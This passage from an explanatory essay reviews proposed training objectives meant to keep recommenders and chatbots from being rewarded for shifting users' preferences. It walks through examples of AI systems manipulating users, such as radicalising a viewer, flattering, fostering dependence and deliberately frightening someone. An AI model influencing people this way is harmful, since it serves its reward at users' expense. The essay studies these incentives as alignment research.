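| Acceptable history | What produced the preference, and whether she would have resisted it |
| Aspiration | Whether she had glimpsed something good before she changed |
| Weighted selves | How much each self values each life, on a common scale, and the weight each deserves |
| Self-determination | Whether she could have slowed, stopped or reversed the change, and knew it |

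Developers could collect some of this. A video app could ask new users which of their tastes they would be happy for it to change, and keep the answers. It could show a user how her recommendations had shifted over six months and ask whether she objected, though her answer would reflect her new tastes. To reduce that problem, the company could describe the same process to similar people who had not yet been through it and ask whether they would object.

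Self-determination is probably the easiest to check, because part of it depends on the app rather than the user's mind. Engineers can press "show me less of this" on test accounts and measure how much the feed changes. But if the button works and a user never presses it, she may be content, or the app may have removed her wish to stop.

If the system were also trained on whether users were glad to have changed, their answers would become a kind of final reward, and the system would have the same incentive to influence those answers.

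## Objectives and methods that allow for changing preferences

A developer who wants to avoid rewarding influence could score the system by preferences it did not shape, limit how far it may shift people's preferences, or stop using preferences as the target. Carroll and colleagues (2024) compare eight objectives and conclude that each either rewards some unwanted influence or is too cautious to be practical. Four of them are real-time reward, final reward, initial reward, and a one-step horizon. The other four, along with several proposals by other researchers, are attempts to improve on these.

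### Using the preferences people would have had anyway

The natural-shifts reward rates each action as the person would have rated it at that time if the system had never acted. If Nₜ(a) is the rating that action a would get, on average, from the person as she would have been at step t without the system, the objective is

natural-shifts reward = N₀(a₀) + N₁(a₁) + N₂(a₂) + …

This avoids one kind of lock-in. If a teenager would have outgrown a cartoon by the spring, showing it to her in the summer doesn't raise the feed's score. It also protects Bob, who would have gone on disliking conspiracy theories, because converting him never raises the score.

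To use this objective, a developer has to predict how each person would have developed without the system. Even a perfect prediction would leave two problems. First, Derek would have gone on wanting to be a poet without the system, so the assistant still turns him into an unhappy one. Second, the objective ranks clickbait above news. In the earlier example, a trusting reader gives news 10 points and clickbait 12, but clickbait disillusions her, and she then gives everything 4. She would have stayed trusting without the system's clickbait, so the objective scores ten steps of clickbait at 10 × 12 = 120 and ten steps of news at 100. Her actual ratings of the clickbait add up to only 12 + 9 × 4 = 48.

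A stricter version keeps real-time reward but allows only policies that leave the person's development exactly as it would have been without the AI. This rules out the clickbait and Derek's unhappy career, but also the AI personal trainer. In most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, the only policy it allows is to do nothing. Their definition of a cognitive state includes beliefs, so the constraint, read literally, would stop an app from telling someone it is going to rain.

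### Predicting a shift and penalising it

A company might accept some influence on users' preferences but want to know how much a new recommender would have before releasing it. Carroll and colleagues (2022) propose learning this from records of what users saw and picked. They train a neural network to estimate a user's current preferences from her history, and a fixed formula converts those preferences into the probability that she picks each item on a menu. Training adjusts the network so that these probabilities fit users' actual choices.

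The company can then simulate the new recommender. The recommender offers a menu, the model picks an item as the user might, and that pick is added to her history, which changes the next estimate of her preferences. Repeating this many times gives a forecast of how the recommender would change her tastes.

To judge the forecast, the researchers define "safe shifts", which are changes they trust not to be especially harmful. One crude candidate is no change at all. Another is the way people's tastes would develop under random recommendations, the stand-in for having no recommender. The distance between a forecast and the safe shift is

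distance = sum over steps of (engagement with what she watched − engagement the same items would get under her safe preferences)

Suppose a woman's liking for woodworking videos would have stayed at 0.2 but rises to 0.8 under the new recommender. Each woodworking video she watches then adds 0.6 to the distance. If the company subtracts the distance from engagement with weight λ, each step scores

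(1 − λ) × engagement under her actual tastes + λ × engagement under her safe tastes

With λ at 0.5, the video scores 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5 instead of 0.8. With λ at 1 and random recommendations as the safe shift, the penalty becomes the natural-shifts reward and has the same weakness. The distance is positive when a system increases people's liking for what it shows them and negative when it reduces that liking, so it doesn't flag the disillusioned reader of clickbait as a problem.

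In simulation, the learned model predicted preference changes almost as well as the true rules did. On the metric, a recommender trained by reinforcement learning scored 35% worse than a myopic one, which scored 40% worse than a recommender trained with the penalty. The penalised recommender was trained to improve this metric, so its score shows that the training worked, but not that real users would be better off. Carroll and colleagues report that the penalised recommender still generated engagement.

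On a real platform, the forecasts would depend on the formula that links preferences to choices, which the researchers assume rather than learn. They would also depend on records from many different recommenders, since data from one kind of feed doesn't show how people would respond to another. Because no list of safe shifts is complete, the penalty will sometimes apply to changes that people would welcome.

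### Removing the incentive but not the side effects

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) try to remove a system's incentive to change people without requiring it to leave them unchanged. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what we want for it and easy to do harm by deliberately acting on it. Examples include a user's preferences and the market price of an asset.

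Farquhar and colleagues use a causal diagram. For a video app, the diagram has boxes for the app's recommendation, the user's viewing history, her preferences and the app's score. Arrows run from the recommendation to her history and preferences, from her history to her preferences, and from her history and preferences to the score. The app can therefore raise its score by changing her preferences. Farquhar and colleagues erase both arrows that lead to her preferences, then fill in the preferences she would have had if the app had taken some default action. The app learns to maximise the score in this altered diagram.

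Suppose a woodworking video has a 5% chance of a click today and, by strengthening the user's taste for woodworking, will bring an extra 0.04 clicks later. A cookery video has a 6% chance of a click today and no later effect. An app that maximises total clicks picks woodworking, with 0.09 expected clicks against 0.06. A path-specific objective excludes the 0.04 clicks that come from changing the user's taste, so an app using it picks cookery. But if the woodworking video had a 7% chance of a click today, the app would show it, and the user's taste for woodworking would grow just as much.

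Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge such side effects. Their method is safe only if the delicate thing is also stable, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do harm. They compare this to a puzzle box that opens easily under the right pressure but survives being used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because most people can think critically and independently despite influences from many directions. The long-running surveys of adults' opinions fit that suggestion, but the experiments on new and weak preferences give much less reason to expect someone's taste for videos to be stable. Carroll and colleagues point out in their 2024 paper that Farquhar and colleagues' simulated recommender suggests that many real settings are not stable.

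Measurement is also a problem. To score six months of recommendations, the developer needs to know how a user who has watched six months of woodworking videos would respond if she still had the tastes of someone who had never seen them, and no real user is in that position. Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments can identify these effects only over a single step. Over longer periods, the developer has to rely on a model of how tastes change, and that model may be wrong.

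### What counts as doing nothing

All of these methods compare a person with how she would have been otherwise. That baseline is fairly clear for a robot that has not yet arrived, but much less clear for a feed that someone has used every day for ten years.

The rules of preference change described earlier show how much the choice matters. Suppose exposure and adaptation act together at the same speeds as before, 0.1 and 0.05. A feed of only woodworking videos then holds a woman's interest in them at about 0.67. Other videos count as 0.

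| What "doing nothing" means | Where her interest would settle | Apparent influence of the feed |
|---|---|---|
| She has no app | 0 | 0.67 |
| She gets random videos, 1 in 20 about woodworking | 0.03 | 0.63 |
| She gets posts in order of time from accounts she follows, half about woodworking | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Her present feed continues | 0.67 | 0 |

Researchers who study whether social media algorithms amplify certain content have used versions of the first three, and Carroll and colleagues report that a chronological feed may be the most common. But she may follow all those woodworkers because the app suggested them, so this seemingly neutral baseline can include some of the app's past influence. Using her current tastes as the baseline has the same effect, because it treats everything the feed has already done to her as natural.

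A company can measure some of these differences by experiment. *Constructive Alignment* cites a randomised study before the 2018 US election in which people who gave up Facebook followed the news less, became less polarised and reported higher well-being. But their friends and the newspapers they read kept using it, so the study can't show what the participants would have been like if Facebook had never existed, and nobody can run an experiment that would.

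The right comparison may also depend on what the service is for. *Constructive Alignment* suggests comparing an educational system with a human tutor, since a pupil whose preferences develop as if she had no teacher has been poorly taught. It also notes that a baseline of no intervention works badly for people whose lives are already shaped by addiction, discrimination or violence, because keeping to that baseline preserves the harm. Carroll and colleagues conclude that developers should be especially careful about a service's influence when it is especially hard to say what inaction would mean for that service.

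### Deciding which preferences are the right ones

If no baseline is satisfactory, a developer could choose one set of preferences and rate everything by it, whatever the person wants at the time. Carroll and colleagues call this privileged reward. The chosen preferences might be ones the person really has, such as their preferences when sober and rested, or ones a researcher works out by correcting the person's mistakes.

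Correcting for people's mistakes is attractive because raw behaviour can mislead. A system that took every chess move as a sign of what the player wants would conclude that a beginner is trying to lose. To make the correction, the developer needs a model of how people go wrong. Carroll and colleagues cite work proving that, in general, a system can't learn people's biases from their behaviour without further assumptions. For example, the same clicks could come from a woman who watches accident videos until 2 a.m. because she wants to, or from one who wants to sleep but is bad at resisting.

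Other proposals rely on hypothetical preferences. In 2004 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition, which is roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and "were more the people [they] wished [they] were". Some philosophers define what is right by the judgements of an ideal observer, who is fully informed, impartial and calm. Developers cannot collect ratings from such idealised people, so someone has to guess what the ratings would be.

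A well-chosen standard would prevent much harm. If it came from Bob's original self, the AI would leave him alone. Diana's AI personal trainer could nudge her if the standard came from her energetic self. But Bob's and Diana's ratings follow the same pattern, so the developer would have to decide to rely on Bob's first self but Diana's second. A privileged standard also doesn't guarantee that the person will keep the preferences it is based on. Even if it consists of Derek's ambitions, the assistant will still turn him into someone who doesn't share them.

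Developers who never discuss which standard to use still choose one. A reward model learns a mixture of many people's ratings, and Carroll and colleagues regard that mixture as a privileged set of preferences that happened to come out of the data. A company that chose its standard openly and let users dispute it could at least defend its choice.

### Influence that every possible self prefers

Carroll and colleagues propose an objective, ParetoUD, that doesn't favour any one self. A policy is unambiguously desirable if the person would prefer it to inaction in every cognitive state that the system could bring about. The system must pick an unambiguously desirable policy that is also Pareto efficient, meaning that no other unambiguously desirable policy is better for one self without being worse for another, as each self judges it.

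Their example of a case where it permits help is Taylor, who can't decide between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. An AI assistant can encourage either career or do nothing. With invented numbers, Taylor might rate the options like this:

| Taylor's state | Assistant does nothing | Assistant encourages cooking | Assistant encourages teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| As a cook | 0 | 10 | 4 |
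| As a teacher | 0 | 4 | 10 |

The cook and the teacher disagree about which career is best, but all three selves think either is better than staying stuck, so both kinds of encouragement pass. Switching between them would make either the cook or the teacher worse off, so both are also efficient, while inaction is not. The developer doesn't have to compare one self's points with another's. If the teacher multiplied all her ratings by 1,000, the result would be the same, so the system can't pass the test by making later selves more enthusiastic. However, the test doesn't determine which career to encourage, and a system that picked one at random would decide a large part of Taylor's life.

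In Bob's case, the test rules out any policy that ever shows him a conspiracy video. His natural self rates such a video 110 points below inaction, even for times when he might have become a conspiracy theorist. His converted self would gain 200 points from each video, but that can't offset his natural self's objection. This is the right result for Bob, but Diana's ratings have the same pattern, so the test also rules out a nudge from her trainer, no matter how grateful she would be after the workout.

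*Constructive Alignment* objects that the system would often do nothing because, it says, inaction always satisfies ParetoUD. That explanation isn't quite right, since inaction always passes the unanimity test but fails the efficiency test when something better is available, as in Taylor's case. The objective is so cautious because every possible self has a veto, including selves that only a harmful system would produce. If an assistant could frighten a patient so badly that he would refuse all treatment, that possible self could block the treatment even if the assistant never frightened him. The more states a system can bring about, the more vetoes there are, so a more capable system may have fewer permitted ways to help.

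Unanimity also doesn't guarantee acceptable methods. In an example that Carroll and colleagues admit is rather implausible, someone drinks too little water, and an assistant can make them drink more by increasing their anxiety about dehydration. ParetoUD permits a mild version of this influence. The ratings include the discomfort of anxiety but can't capture an objection to being frightened on purpose. Carroll and colleagues say the case is hard to judge.

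### A budget for influence

The authors of *Constructive Alignment*, Max Kanwal and Caryn Tran, regard influence as natural and unavoidable, so they propose limiting it instead of forbidding it. A system would try to improve a person's well-being, as best it can estimate it, while staying within several constraints. The one they call bounded influence compares the person's expected preferences under the system with her expected preferences under a reference policy:

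gap at step t = distance between (average preferences under the system) and (average preferences under the reference policy)

The sum of the gaps over all steps must stay within a budget B, and no single gap may exceed a maximum δ. How to measure a gap depends on how the developer represents preferences. It might be the ordinary distance between two lists of numbers, or a measure of how differently the two versions of the person would choose from the same menu. A company could approximate the difference in choices by giving two groups of users the same menu of videos. If one group picked woodworking 20% of the time and the other 5%, the gap would be 0.15.

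The formula limits the size of the gap, although the paper presents the maximum as a limit on how quickly preferences may change. Suppose δ is 0.3 and B is 3. A system that moved someone's interest from 0.2 to 0.5 overnight would stay within the maximum, while one that took a year to move it from 0.2 to 0.51 would exceed it. To limit speed, the developer would have to cap how much the gap grows at each step. A cap of 0.05, for instance, would spread the overnight change over six steps.

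The budget also counts a lasting change again at every step, so, oddly, a small lasting change can use up more of it than a larger temporary one. A mild new interest that persists, with a gap of 0.1, uses up a budget of 3 in 30 steps, while a gap of 0.3 that disappears after nine steps uses only 2.7. Over a long enough period, a teacher who gave a pupil a permanent love of reading would exceed any fixed budget, unless the reference policy also gave the pupil that love of reading.

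Averaging can hide large changes. If a system is equally likely to push someone's political views 0.4 to the left or 0.4 to the right, her average position doesn't move, so the gap is zero and the influence is allowed. Measuring the distance in each possible future before averaging would give 0.4.

The other constraints cover some of what a budget misses. One forbids the system from making people's factual beliefs less accurate where those beliefs shape what they want, which would protect Bob if the theories are false. Another requires that the person, looking back at the end, not regret the whole course of events. Like final reward, this constraint alone would reward influence over her final judgement, but the budget limits how far the system can go. The framework also separates the algorithm's actions from the interface's design, so a company could ask whether a change came from its model's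 recommendations or from a feature such as autoplay.

Kanwal and Tran call the formalism a sketch. They leave the distances, limits and reference policy for others to choose, and they report no experiment. The formalism is probably more useful as a list of what a company should measure than as something to train with now. They sensibly suggest that the requirements should grow with a system's influence, so a companion chatbot might need an influence budget even though a calculator doesn't.

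### Asking at a better time

A simpler response is to change what people are asked and when. Carroll and colleagues' analysis implies that the timing of feedback, such as a thumbs-up, determines which version of a user's preferences the system is trained to satisfy. If users rate every turn of a conversation, training on the total comes close to real-time reward. If they rate the whole conversation at the end, it is closer to final reward, and if they describe what they want before it starts, it is closer to initial reward.

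If people are asked about their preferences before exposure to a system, the system can't have influenced their answers yet. But they may not have much to report. A woman who has never seen a woodworking video can't know whether she would enjoy one, so she may make up an answer on the spot. Her answer will also go out of date, and a system that keeps following it risks locking her into her old preferences.

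Asking for ratings after a delay gives passing reactions time to fade. In the British persuasion experiment, most of the chatbots' effect on people's opinions had gone after about ten months, so late ratings would have reflected little of it. But a system trained on late ratings would still be rewarded for influence that lasts. Suppose flattery raises a user's approval by 10 points on the day and by nothing a month later, while encouraging her to depend on the chatbot raises it by 4 points on the day and 3 a month later. Switching from immediate to late ratings would then reward encouraging dependence over flattery. Late ratings also miss people who have stopped using the service, some of whom left because they disliked what it was doing to them.

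A developer could train only on changes that people approve of both before and after they happen. This resembles ParetoUD with two selves instead of all possible ones, so it is less strict and much easier to carry out. It would block the flattery if people said beforehand that they wanted honest advice. It would also block some changes that people come to treasure without having wanted them, like the one in the earlier example of the adopted child.

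Companies can also ask a different question. A feed could learn from what users say they would ideally like to watch as well as from what they click on. Suppose a user clicks on 30% of accident videos and 10% of tutorials, but gives accident videos a score of 0.05 and tutorials 0.60 when asked what she would like her feed to contain. If stated ideals have weight w and clicks have weight 1 − w, the scores are

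accident video = 0.30(1 − w) + 0.05w = 0.30 − 0.25w

tutorial = 0.10(1 − w) + 0.60w = 0.10 + 0.50w

The tutorial ranks first once w is above about 0.27. Clicks then fall from 30 to 10 per hundred recommendations, so a company judging the change by engagement would think it had made the feed much worse. To find out whether the feed was worse, the company would need to ask users some time later whether their time had been well spent, and see whether they kept coming back.

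Stated ideals help most when people disown their impulses, as in the story of the party guest and the chips. They don't help much if the feed has changed the ideals too. People may also describe the viewer they want to appear to be, and a feed based on those descriptions could recommend many documentaries they never watch.

### Norms in place of preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues question whether developers should align a system with an individual's preferences at all. They argue that a system should instead meet the standards appropriate to its role. On their view, a system with a narrow task should meet standards specific to that task, and a general chatbot should meet the standards of a good assistant.

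On this view, annotators' comparisons in RLHF are still useful as evidence of the standards they apply. For example, an annotator who marks one answer as less harmful than another is applying a standard of harmlessness, and the reward model learns an approximation of that standard. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think it is a mistake to describe this as recovering a "true reward function" in anyone's head.

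This changes what a system can gain from influence. A good adviser doesn't tell people they did nothing wrong just because they would like to hear it, so a chatbot held to that standard would not score better by flattering people or teaching them to enjoy flattery. Norms can also forbid some methods of influence directly. A rule against frightening people on purpose would settle the dehydration case, which the person's ratings could not settle.

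Norms are not obviously harder to shift than preferences. They are protected against a system that influences one person at a time, because one user's change of taste doesn't alter what people expect of a doctor or a librarian. Many others uphold the norm, professions and the law may put it in writing, and anyone can appeal to it. This protection is weaker against a service with hundreds of millions of users, which could change what a whole society expects. If most people get their advice from agreeable chatbots, they may come to think that a good adviser is agreeable. Carroll and colleagues suggest that their model could describe a society with changing collective preferences as well as a person. The same question would then arise of whether the earlier or the later society's standards count.

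Developers would also have to learn the norms from people, and would face many of the same problems with labels. Raters in the PluriHarms dataset applied a standard of harm, yet they sometimes gave very different scores to requests that the researchers considered equivalent. Training raters in a written standard would make them more consistent, but that consistency would be a result of the training and could not justify the standard, which would need some other justification.

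Norms are hardest to set for new roles. People broadly agree on what a good pharmacist does, but a video feed could be treated as a librarian, a broadcaster, a shop or a friend with similar tastes, and each has different duties. A librarian who noticed that a reader wanted only accident stories might suggest something else, while a shop would stock more of them. Many roles are also defined partly by preferences, since part of being a good assistant is finding out what someone wants and helping them get it. Norms can specify how a system may influence those preferences, but the system will still need some way to learn them.

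The remedies deal with different parts of the static-preference assumption:

| Remedy | Existence: the person already has a preference | Stability: it lasts | Independence: the system does not change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural-shifts reward and shift penalties | Assume it | Follow changes expected without the system | Discount tastes the system has created, but allow side effects |
| No-influence constraint | Assumes it | Follows changes expected without the system | Forbids influence, and most help with it |
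| Path-specific objective | Assumes it | Follows changes expected under a default action | Removes the incentive, but allows side effects |
| Privileged preferences | Replace missing preferences with a chosen standard | Ignore later changes, with a risk of lock-in | Keep the standard fixed, though the person may still change |
| ParetoUD | Assumes every possible self has a view | Counts every possible self | Allows only influence that all of them prefer to inaction |
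| Bounded influence | Allows preferences to form during use | Expects change | Limits the gap from a chosen baseline |
| Feedback before exposure | Often fails for unfamiliar things | Goes out of date | Protects the answer from the system |
| Feedback after a delay | Gives people time to form a view | Filters out passing reactions | Rewards influence that lasts |
| Stated ideals | May collect answers made up on the spot | Need repeated checks | Remain open to influence |
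| Role-based norms | Do not need the user to have a view on each answer | Change as society does | Resist shifts in one user, less so in a whole population |
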